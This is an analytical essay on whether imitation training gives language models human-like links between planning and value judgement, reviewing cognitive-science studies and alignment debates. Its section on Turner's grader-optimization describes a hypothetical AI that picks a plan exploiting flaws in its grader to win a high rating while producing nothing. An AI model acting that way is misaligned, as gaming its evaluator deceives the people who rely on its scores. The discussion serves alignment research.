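### What gets into the record

People learn a lot about planning and value from language. A child hears that lying is wrong long before she can work out the consequences, and an employee may start a pension because her colleagues have one, without picturing old age. Some writers on AI go further and suggest that human values are mostly verbal concepts and the associations between them, only loosely tied to inborn drives such as hunger, and that long-term planning is a set of habits people learn from one another. If they are right, text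 contains much of the machinery for planning and value judgement, and a model could acquire it in roughly the way people do.

The opposing view is that text mostly reports the results of thinking. In the dinner experiments, people thought of dishes they usually liked and dropped the ones that didn't suit the occasion. Someone who later describes her evening in an email will mention the soup she cooked, but probably not the steak she rejected in half a second. Her judgement also shapes the email by keeping things out of it, such as an insult she thought of and decided against. But the email is the same whether one part of her mind proposed the insult and another vetoed it, or it never occurred to her.

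Language models pick up some quirks of human reasoning from text. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, and they do better when the rule is realistic than when it is arbitrary. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports the same advantage in several older models, including GPT-3.5. But this shows only that familiar content helps. Evidence of shared machinery would have to connect planning with evaluation.

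Errors could show whether a person uses the same machinery to plan and to judge value. Suppose a manager misjudges the worth of overtime in one case out of five. If she uses one mechanism to evaluate both her own plans and other people's, both evaluations will be wrong in 20% of cases. If she uses two mechanisms that err equally often but independently, both will be wrong in only 4%. A large enough collection of her plans and judgements would reveal the difference, although a false belief about overtime could mislead both mechanisms at once and make them look like one.

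Imitating human output may also miss the timing of human thought. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) measured how long players thought before each move in over 12 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. Players took longer in positions where further thought was more beneficial, and the relationship was stronger in better players. Thinking time therefore reflects how worthwhile it is to continue the search, which links planning to evaluation. But a bare list of moves, or an essay, doesn't record thinking time.

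So the second premise is partly true. Records contain many traces of what people value and how they reason, and some of how hard they thought. They contain far fewer traces of which mechanisms were involved, and ordinary text often lacks the details needed to interpret those traces.

### Two systems with identical transcripts

Two systems could write exactly the same reasoning but produce it differently. Suppose both compare options A and B from the earlier tree and write that A is worth 70 and B is worth 40, so choosing B would be foolish. The first system scores the plans as it builds them and bases its verdict on those scores. The second has a plan and a verdict stored for every case and retrieves both.

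Imitation training adjusts a network to reduce its average error in predicting the record:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the record, wᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the network assigns to that token given the earlier ones. If each token gets the same probability from both systems, L is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that scores its plans.

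If two authors with different machinery write identical transcripts, training on either author's transcripts produces the same network, given the same starting point and training procedure. That network can't have the same machinery as both authors. The third premise therefore holds only if transcripts contain marks that distinguish such authors, or if networks tend towards the human arrangement whoever wrote the transcripts.

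The second system would have to store every case, so pure retrieval is unlikely on varied problems. The A/B tree contains four amounts. If each could take four values, there would be 4⁴ = 256 cases, which a network could easily store. A tree with three successive choices between two options contains 14 amounts, which gives 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, cases. A network that correctly predicts the reasoning in cases that were not in its training data must be computing something.

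Two systems can write the same words but compute them differently. One could use a single scorer for both plans and verdicts, while another could use one scorer for plans and an exact copy for verdicts. A single scorer needs fewer parameters than two, which may favour sharing. But most language models pass information through their layers in one direction, and each layer has its own parameters, so the network can't run a scorer in layer 20 a second time while processing the same token. If it needs fresh scores in both early and late layers, it may have to learn two scorers.

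### Predicting a speaker and being like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that predicting people's words is a different task from being like those people, and can be harder. For example, a web page might list the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The page's author picked the primes and multiplied them, but a network that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factorise it to predict the primes. The network therefore needs a different algorithm from the author's to produce the same text.

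One reply is that human-like structure may often be the most efficient means of predicting human behaviour. A chess player's moves depend on what she foresaw and how good she thought it was. The simplest way for a network to predict her moves may be to look ahead and score positions much as she does.

Imitating human reasoning could plausibly reproduce human machinery for some tasks, but the most efficient way to do a task depends on the system doing it. People think slowly, a few steps at a time, and remember little of what they read, whereas a network has thousands of units working in parallel and can store a vast number of patterns. The network also has to predict millions of writers who disagree with one another. If it has a component that scores options, that component must estimate how good each writer would think an option is. A person often needs only her own judgement, which also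 moves her to act.

Board games offer a cleaner test than essays, because the possible moves and their results are known. In 2023, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained networks to predict people's moves in more than ten million games of four-in-a-row. They compared the networks' predictions with those of the model with a separate search and scorer, and used the differences to improve that model. The networks therefore captured regularities in human play that the model had not. The networks' accuracy doesn't show whether they searched ahead or learned which moves people tend to make in each type of position.

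### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B, to predict participants' responses in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it on plain-text transcripts of the experiments, which covered many kinds of decisions and included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

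Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did, and better than almost all the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to people's actual responses, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
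| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three uncertain rewards, after training without three-option versions | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Part of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models may come from adapting to individuals. Its input included everything a participant had done so far in the session, so it could adjust its predictions to that person's habits. In these tests, each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants.

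Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which Centaur made a whole series of choices without seeing any made by a person. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and others mixed, as people's do. The variety is impressive, but it also supports Yudkowsky's distinction, because one network reproduced a population of different learners, which no one person does. The dispute over the two-step task also makes it a weak guide to mechanism.

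Centaur also predicted choices in experiments on moral decisions and on long sequences of decisions, neither of which appeared in its training data. A single network can therefore handle both planning and moral judgement, but that doesn't show that the same part of the network does both. Binz and colleagues mostly leave the study of Centaur's internal workings to future research.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the idea that replicating people's behaviour indicates that a model's mechanisms align with those of human thought. It also argues that researchers need to examine such a model's training data carefully before they interpret its results. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by adding new parameters to Llama, only 0.15% of the total, and left Llama's own parameters unchanged. A small addition can change behaviour a great deal, but most of Centaur's organisation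 probably came from Llama. Llama's training therefore matters at least as much to the argument about shared machinery as the experiments used to train Centaur.

### Predicting brain activity

A network that merely copied people's choices might have nothing in common with their brains, so Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's hidden states with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's states predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in every layer they tested. A conventional cognitive model did much worse than Centaur.

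Centaur was not trained on brain scans, so this is evidence that imitation training brought some of its representations closer to the brain's. But the test has the same weakness as a probe. Hidden states contain many numbers describing the options, the past rewards and the wording of the task, and a regression can use whichever happen to follow brain activity. A conventional cognitive model provides far fewer numbers for the regression to use.

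Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, used a task that required more planning. Thirty-two people in a brain scanner learned unfamiliar video games, discovering the rules as they played. The researchers also gave the games to eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and to networks trained on the games by reinforcement learning. Most of the reasoning models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while the reinforcement-learning networks needed vastly more. The reasoning models' hidden states also predicted brain activity about ten times as well as the other networks' hidden states did.

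Botos and colleagues took the hidden states just before the models would have begun to write, and cleared the models' memory between steps. The models represented the current position without planning a move or reasoning about one. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match concerns how the models represent the game, and say that they are missing the signal from active learning and planning. The best correlations were only about 0.07 to 0.10, which is within the usual range for studies of this kind but means that the models accounted for 1% or less of the variation.

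After winning a level once, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one appeared in their written reasoning. This was less common in larger models, so it may reflect limited ability more than a basic difference in organisation.

### Thinking time and reasoning length

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) compared the time people took to solve a problem with the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote before answering. The model wrote more tokens for problems that took people longer. Of the seven kinds of problem described in the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, while a set of puzzles with coloured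 grids took the most of both. The correlation between time and tokens averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 among the averages for the seven kinds.

The match between people and reasoning models is real, but almost any method would produce some of it. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, for a child or a cash register. Reasoning models also learn to write long solutions partly through rewards for correct answers, and Fedorenko points out that their builders don't care whether the models work like people. The match may therefore come from the problems themselves and be weak evidence about imitation.

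*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes three published criticisms. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy in five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long solutions even to trivial sums. Another critic argued that written reasoning may help the model produce its later words without describing what it computes. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a match at Marr's top level, which concerns what a rational system should do with the problem, and not at the level of the algorithm. On that reading, the result doesn't affect the third premise.

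Hu and Wang then tested two models at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human response times hardly changed, but neither did the length of the reasoning on many tasks, so the test had little chance of finding an effect. Their results on arithmetic are more informative. Carrying slowed people down on sums written in digits, but not reliably on sums written in words. The larger model showed a similar pattern in the length of its reasoning, which suggests some sensitivity to a problem's format as well as its difficulty.

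People and reasoning models differ, however, in how long they persist at problems they fail to solve. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas reasoning models wrote more when they failed. Some people evidently gave up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, against 79 in the slowest quarter.

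People seem to stop when further work looks unpromising, while the models carry on. Deciding whether to continue means evaluating the search itself, so this difference bears more directly on the link between planning and evaluation than total thinking time does. But Wang couldn't identify individual participants, so the explanation may instead be that more persistent people were better at the puzzles. The difference may also depend on the task, since in a relational-reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

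### Copying the text of reasoning

If imitation training makes a model more likely to be organised internally like the author it imitates, a model that learns from another model's written reasoning should come to divide its effort among problems in the same way. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six "student" models in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The students had learned to reproduce reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

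The average correlation between reasoning length and human response time was 0.64 for R1. Training the student models to copy R1's text lowered theirs from 0.53 to 0.34. The training made them write about as much as R1 overall, but they didn't write more on the particular problems where R1 did.

The drop in correlation means that the students must have changed how much they wrote on one problem relative to another, as well as how much they wrote overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that each student multiplied the length of its old answers by about 2.44, but multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, since they counted the whole answer for the starting models but only the marked reasoning for the students.

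One proposed explanation is based on how the training works. Imitation weights every token in a solution equally, including filler. Reinforcement learning rewards a solution only when it reaches the right answer, so it tends to preserve long reasoning where it helps. This would explain how a student model can learn the style of careful reasoning without learning when to use it.

The experiment counts against a simple version of the third premise, in which copying the words is enough to copy the process. It doesn't refute the premise itself, which is about networks that reproduce the records well, because these student networks didn't fully do so. Their training text also came from a machine. A closer test would use timestamped transcripts of people thinking aloud and measure whether the network learned when people give up as well as what they say.

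### What reinforcement learning changes

The fourth premise assumes that imitation comes first and reinforcement learning later. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes this order as standard, with a model first learning from examples of good answers to prepare it for reinforcement learning. But the paper also describes a common shortcut for small reasoning models, which is to train them on the output of a large model that has already been through reinforcement learning. The small model then imitates reasoning that reinforcement learning has changed, so the text it copies is a poor record of human machinery.

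Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to remove the correlation between a model's output length and human response times, and may strengthen it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came from the same base network, but only R1 went through extensive reinforcement learning for written reasoning. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the correlation was 0.56 for V3 and 0.64 for R1. On the grid puzzles, Wang found essentially no correlation for V3 and correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for the reasoning models. V3 solved under 5% of those puzzles, so its output length may be a poor measure of how it allocates effort.

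These results are encouraging for anyone who wants models to spend effort where people do, but they are less helpful to the four-premise argument. If rewards produce the resemblance, imitation isn't needed to explain it. A resemblance that survives reinforcement learning also doesn't show that the network's internal organisation has survived.

Reinforcement learning could also remove the habits that reveal how human evaluation affects planning. A model that imitated people closely would sometimes stop looking ahead after a large loss, as people did in the six-state task, and so choose B over A. Reinforcement learning would discourage this mistake and leave alone any habits that people share with an ideal planner.

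*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* describes how language models came to make intuitive errors like people's, which then disappeared in ChatGPT. In one type of question, a colony doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to reach full size. It reaches half that size on day 59, but many people are tempted to answer 30. ChatGPT differed from earlier models in more than its use of reinforcement learning, so this history doesn't show why the errors disappeared.

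Losing a habit does not prove that a network's machinery has changed. In the pruning model, lowering the probability of stopping the search after a loss would remove the mistake but leave the search and the scorer unchanged. Training could also produce a new planner that bypasses the old one. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to apply the same disruptions to a network before and after reinforcement learning, and compare whether planning and moral judgement fail together or separately.

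### The weakest premise

The third premise is the weakest. The studies of Centaur and of thinking effort show that networks can predict what people do, and the brain scans suggest that some of the networks' representations resemble ours, but none of this shows that imitation training selected the human way of connecting planning and evaluation. Models often choose against a value that a probe can read from their hidden states, which gives some reason to doubt that it did, though people also ignore their better judgement.

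A network could still have the human arrangement for a reason other than imitation. If time is limited and the future is uncertain, it may be efficient for both brains and networks to store rough values and search further only when that is likely to improve the decision. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* compares people with reinforcement-learning agents that can act at once or first imagine a sequence of moves. It measures the agents' thinking time by the number of sequences they imagine. If such agents come to think longest in the same situations as people, the demands of planning may be enough to produce the similarity.

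Researchers could better test the third premise by training networks to imitate programs whose machinery they already know. Two programs could play four-in-a-row and also judge finished positions from other players' games. The first would use one scorer for both jobs, while the second would use two equally accurate scorers with independent errors. Researchers would train many networks on each program's moves and judgements, then disrupt whatever each network used to score its own moves.

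If the networks trained on the first program then lost both abilities, and those trained on the second lost only their ability to choose moves, imitation would have reproduced each program's arrangement. If all the networks developed a shared scorer, or all developed separate ones, the arrangement would come from the networks rather than the programs. Researchers could then make the two programs' errors gradually more alike to find out how strong the marks in a record must be for imitation to reproduce the arrangement, and look for marks that strong in human writing.

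## Whether values can be changed separately from planning

Suppose an AI system that schedules deliveries gives too little weight to drivers' rest. If it has a planner and a separate scorer, engineers could inspect the scorer, raise that weight and leave the planner alone. If its values are part of how it searches, the same correction might also change which schedules it generates and how well it predicts their effects. Being able to change values separately matters most for systems that plan better than their makers, because people would struggle to check those systems' plans one by one and would have more reason to check the values behind them.

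### What a correction should leave unchanged

Successfully correcting a system's values changes its choices, so different choices don't show that its planning has suffered. If engineers redirect an agent from diamonds to emeralds, it will find fewer diamonds. Its planning is intact if it still predicts the results of its actions and its new plans are about as good for finding emeralds as its old plans were for finding diamonds.

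Even when a system has a separate scorer, correcting that scorer may not be enough. People seem to use stored values to think of options and newly computed ones to choose between them, and a system built that way has values in two places. The simulated agent that shortlisted five of its 1,000 actions by cached value earned about 2.4 per action when the two kinds of value had a correlation of 0.5. If engineers replaced only the scorer that makes the final choice, and the new values were unrelated to the cached ones, the shortlist would be no better than five random actions. The best of the five would be worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000. The edit would seem to have damaged the agent's planning, but the agent would still be choosing well from a shortlist based on its old values.

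### Byrnes's thought generator and thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assesses them. The thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or an intention to stand up. Hundreds or thousands of small circuits, the thought assessors, then use that thought to predict signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose responses are mostly inborn. If the thought is of eating a sweet, one assessor predicts a sweet taste. Another predicts the thought's valence, meaning how good it is overall.

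The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information, such as hunger and pain, to rate the thought. A good rating keeps the thought in place, where it can control behaviour, while a bad one clears it and the cortex produces another. Someone may think of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and keep whichever thought is rated higher.

Byrnes argues that finding good actions and estimating their worth are different tasks that need different parts. Both benefit from learning, but the same learning rule can't serve both. Suppose the score of a plan is

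score = estimated worth + b

where b is an adjustable number inside the scorer. The part that looks for plans learns to raise the score. If its learning rule could also adjust b, the easiest way to a higher score would be to raise b without limit. Every plan would then score better and none would be any better.

This is a good argument for training the two parts with different signals, but a weaker one for physically separate parts, because a network can have two outputs that learn from different signals but read from the same layers.

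The magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but finds some support for it. A 2023 study found that disproportionately many of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built detailed instructions into those regions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings are consistent with the brain having many inborn teaching signals, but they don't show that it evaluates a plan separately from making it.

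Even if Byrnes is right about the parts, changing the assessor would also change thinking. He suggests that a brain whose verdict was always "good" would be in something like a manic episode, carrying out whatever plan came up, and that a constant "bad" would resemble depression. He says he is no expert on either condition, but the prediction follows from the theory, because the verdict determines which thoughts last long enough to lead to others.

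The theory may also have little bearing on language models. Byrnes expects AI with general intelligence to have a brain-like design, and doubts that language models will achieve general intelligence. If they do, his model of the brain would be much less useful for AI safety, according to Asterisk.

### The critic as a handle

In reinforcement learning, a critic learns to estimate value and helps train the actor, which picks actions. Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's reward system, proposes in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that human preferences come largely from such a critic. If an AI system had one too, engineers could use it to adjust the system's goals. They would prompt the system to think about helping people, note which internal concepts became active, and strengthen those concepts' connections to the critic's estimate of value.

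Separating values from planning is appealing because one could be changed without the other. Suppose the critic scores a plan by adding the number of people it helps, multiplied by one weight, to the money it earns, multiplied by another. Plan X helps two people and earns 10, while Plan Y helps five and earns 4. With both weights at 1, X scores 12 and Y scores 9. Raising the weight on help to 3 gives X 16 and Y 19, so the system switches to Y, though its predictions about both plans stay the same.

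Herd says this would leave much of the problem unsolved. Engineers would still have to find the right concepts inside the network and decide what they want the system to value. The system's values might also shift later, and this could happen quickly if the critic kept learning. Suppose an edit adds 100 to the value of a state, but nothing the system experiences there supports the increase. If each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error, less than half of the addition is left after seven visits.

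Changing a system's values can affect its planning if the two share layers of a network. Herd notes that the game-playing programs of the AlphaZero family, successors to AlphaGo, use a critic that shares most of its network with the actor. Changing only the critic's final weights would leave the shared layers unchanged, but retraining the whole network to give different values could alter representations that the actor relies on.

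Byrnes has sketched a similar edit, in which engineers would give the concept "human flourishing" a very high value in a trained system and perhaps set every other value to zero. He doesn't know whether the result would be good. One planning difficulty he raises is that a system that puts no value on charging its battery may neglect to charge it, unless it reasons all the way from the battery to human flourishing. He thinks real systems probably need stored values for useful steps, because they can't work out every consequence each time.

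In the A/B tree, for example, a planner who looks one step ahead chooses A only because she remembers what usually follows. If an edit erased her stored values, she would choose B, even though she would predict the first step just as accurately as before. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the system learns new ones from its new goal. He accepts that the system might eventually value the useful steps at the expense of the goal.

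A commenter on Herd's proposal raises another objection. Heroin would strongly excite a person's critic if she took it, yet she may not want to take it. The commenter says this aversion is stored in the actor, which a lifetime of experience has shaped, so anyone who examined only the critic would miss it. Herd replies that people who avoid heroin also predict withdrawal and a ruined life, and that the critic rates those outcomes as terrible.

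Suppose the critic rates the drug's effect at +100 and the aftermath at −300. With the same critic, someone who thinks of both gets a total of −200, while someone who thinks only of the effect gets +100. Herd accepts that the decision depends on whether the aftermath comes to mind, and that the actor probably governs this. So an engineer who could read the critic perfectly would know how the system rates each outcome, but not which outcomes it will consider.

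### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), objects to one use of an evaluator, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor aims to get the highest score it can. He calls this grader-optimization.

His main example is an AI system meant to make diamonds. Suppose it can think of three plans. A mine would produce 10 diamonds, and the grader rates it at 10. A new way of synthesising diamonds would produce 100 and gets a rating of 90. The third plan produces no diamonds, but its description exploits a flaw in the grader's reasoning and gets a rating of 1,000.

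An agent that wants a high rating chooses the third plan. Telling it that the plan produces no diamonds doesn't change its choice, because it doesn't want diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds might also choose the third plan if the description fooled it, but it would switch to the synthesis if it found out that the plan produced none. It also has a reason to find and avoid such mistakes, whereas the first agent has a reason to find and exploit them.

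The danger grows with the number of plans the actor can search. If one plan in a million exploits the grader, an agent that considers three plans at random will almost never find it, while an agent that searches every plan for the highest rating certainly will. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He also considers the design wasteful, because the actor works to exploit the grader while the grader works to prevent it.

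Turner does not object to every system that contains an evaluator. He says that a person who thinks of a few plans, judges each by gut feeling and picks the best is not a grader-optimizer, because she isn't trying to find whatever plan would get the most favourable gut reaction. He also doesn't object to scoring an agent's behaviour during training. His own rough program for a diamond-making agent contains an evaluator. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time and accepts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds.

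In Turner's alternative, values influence which plans the agent generates as well as which one it picks. He imagines a schoolboy who has come to value hard work. When his friends start talking about a video game, the boy predicts that he will daydream in class, so he finds an excuse to leave and walks off to discuss a maths problem. His wish to work hard makes him notice a problem and think of a way round it, but he isn't searching for the plan he would rate as most hard-working. Similarly, Turner expects an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to steer away from thoughts that would trick it.

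He describes the desire for candy as thousands of small rules, such as one that makes a hungry person plan to get candy when it is within reach. Someone who lost one of these rules would still want candy. If he is right, a bad value would be hard to correct, because engineers would have to find most of its rules rather than adjust a single number, and some of those rules would be part of how the agent plans.

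### Whether instilled values avoid the problem

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts that an agent might exploit errors in a grader, but argues that Turner's alternative has a matching problem, because the process that gives the agent its values can also go wrong. Trainers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. The agent could then come to value pictures of diamonds, and it would pursue them as hard as Turner's agent pursues diamonds. Shah also points out that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make the agent safe, because it doesn't pick them at random. Their safety depends on the process that generated them.

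Turner answers that values don't need to be perfect. Someone who prefers pink diamonds and someone who prefers white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about every plan the actor can find, since one large error in a plan's favour is enough to get that plan chosen. Shah replies that a grader needs only to be good enough that its actor can't exploit the remaining errors. He also says he is worried about a value for the wrong thing, not a value with a small piece missing.

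Shah and Turner also disagree about whether an agent that wants diamonds would search for errors in its own judgement of what counts as a diamond. Shah imagines an agent that finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves impurities in the stones. The agent has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Because it is drawn to cheaper processes, its search keeps turning up doubtful cases, and it has to work to defend its concept of a diamond. Turner replies that such an agent may stumble on errors but wants to avoid them, whereas an agent that wants a high rating seeks them out. Byrnes sides partly with Shah, because a stone may fit the agent's concept of a diamond but not the programmer's, and it will then look to the programmer as if the agent has exploited a loophole.

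Another participant defended Turner by arguing that engineers who use a grader must make the actor care about the grader's score and also make the grader impossible to exploit. To instil a value, they only have to make the actor care about diamonds. Shah replied that both tasks depend on judging the system's plans accurately. Trainers who can't do this will sometimes reward the wrong thing and instil the wrong value, and those who can already have a robust grader. He conceded that this argument is loose, since an 80% solution might be enough for instilling a value when a safe grader needs 99%. The other participant agreed that neither design is obviously better, but still found instilled values more promising.

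That gap probably helps Turner's design much more when trainers' mistakes are scattered than when they follow a pattern, as a consistently misled judge's would. Suppose trainers wrongly approve ten plans out of 1,000. If the ten have nothing in common, the other 990 should outweigh them, and the agent may well learn to want diamonds. If all ten involve pictures of diamonds, the agent may learn to want the pictures as well. An agent that wants a high rating could exploit either set of mistakes.

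### What the human findings lend to each view

Evidence from brain damage gives Byrnes and Herd some support, because it suggests that people imagine futures and value rewards with partly different mechanisms. It gives less support to the idea that values can be changed without affecting planning, because damage to the vmPFC can disturb both. The vmPFC evidence doesn't count directly against either proposal, since Herd places the critic mainly in the amygdala and related subcortical areas, and Byrnes expects most thought assessors to be in and around the striatum.

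The experiments on dinners and on pruning provide good support for Turner's claim that values shape which plans people think of. However, this influence was often crude: people couldn't easily turn it off, and it sometimes cost them money. Turner's reflective agent avoids its own errors by choosing what to think about, but these experiments give little reason to expect value-guided thinking to do this reliably.

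The dinner experiments also suggest that if engineers corrected a system with the human arrangement, it might behave like people given a new standard, choosing well from any list but still proposing things that suited the old standard.

This shows only that such designs are possible. A trained network may have none of them. The argument that it would acquire the human design by imitating people assumes that copying people's words also copies their planning and value-judgement machinery, which is doubtful.

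### What would count as evidence in language models

Changing a language model's instructions can be enough to change its goal, so the same model can plan a cheap journey or a fast one. This doesn't show that its values are separate from its planning, because instructions don't change the tendencies it acquired in training. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to pick up useless keys is probably one of these. To correct such a tendency, engineers would have to change the model itself.

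The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes finding the search process inside a network and pointing it at a new target. This would work only if the network has a general search process that takes its target as an input, and also has a concept that matches what people want. Experiments could test both conditions.

A direct test would edit a harmless preference, for example by making a model that prefers trains to buses prefer buses. Researchers would measure three abilities before and after the edit: predicting where each action leads, choosing from a list of plans, and thinking of plans without a list. They would score the plans by the new preference and compare the results with those of a random edit of the same size. The possible arrangements predict different results:

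| Arrangement | Predicting consequences | Choosing from a list | Thinking of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One separate evaluator guides both proposals and choices | Unchanged | Follows the new value | Follows the new value |
| Older stored values guide the proposals | Unchanged | Follows the new value | Still favours the old value |
| Evaluation and prediction use the same parts | Worse | Unreliable | Unreliable |

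The test should include journeys on which the bus is clearly the worse choice. If the model now ignores delays and cost, the edit has changed more than its preference for trains. Researchers should also ask the model to judge trips that other people have already taken. If its own choices change and these judgements don't, the edit has probably changed a habit of action but not whatever the model uses to evaluate trips.

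No published edit of a language model's values appears to have included such measurements of planning before and after. Luo and colleagues steered models towards better actions without changing the goal. Xu and colleagues came closer by measuring mathematics before and after removing value neurons, but the removal damaged an estimate rather than replacing one value with another. Anthropic's experiment with ethical principles changed how a model behaved. Researchers would have to give that model the same planning problems before the training, after it, and again with words such as "honest" removed from its J-space to find out whether the new values left planning intact.
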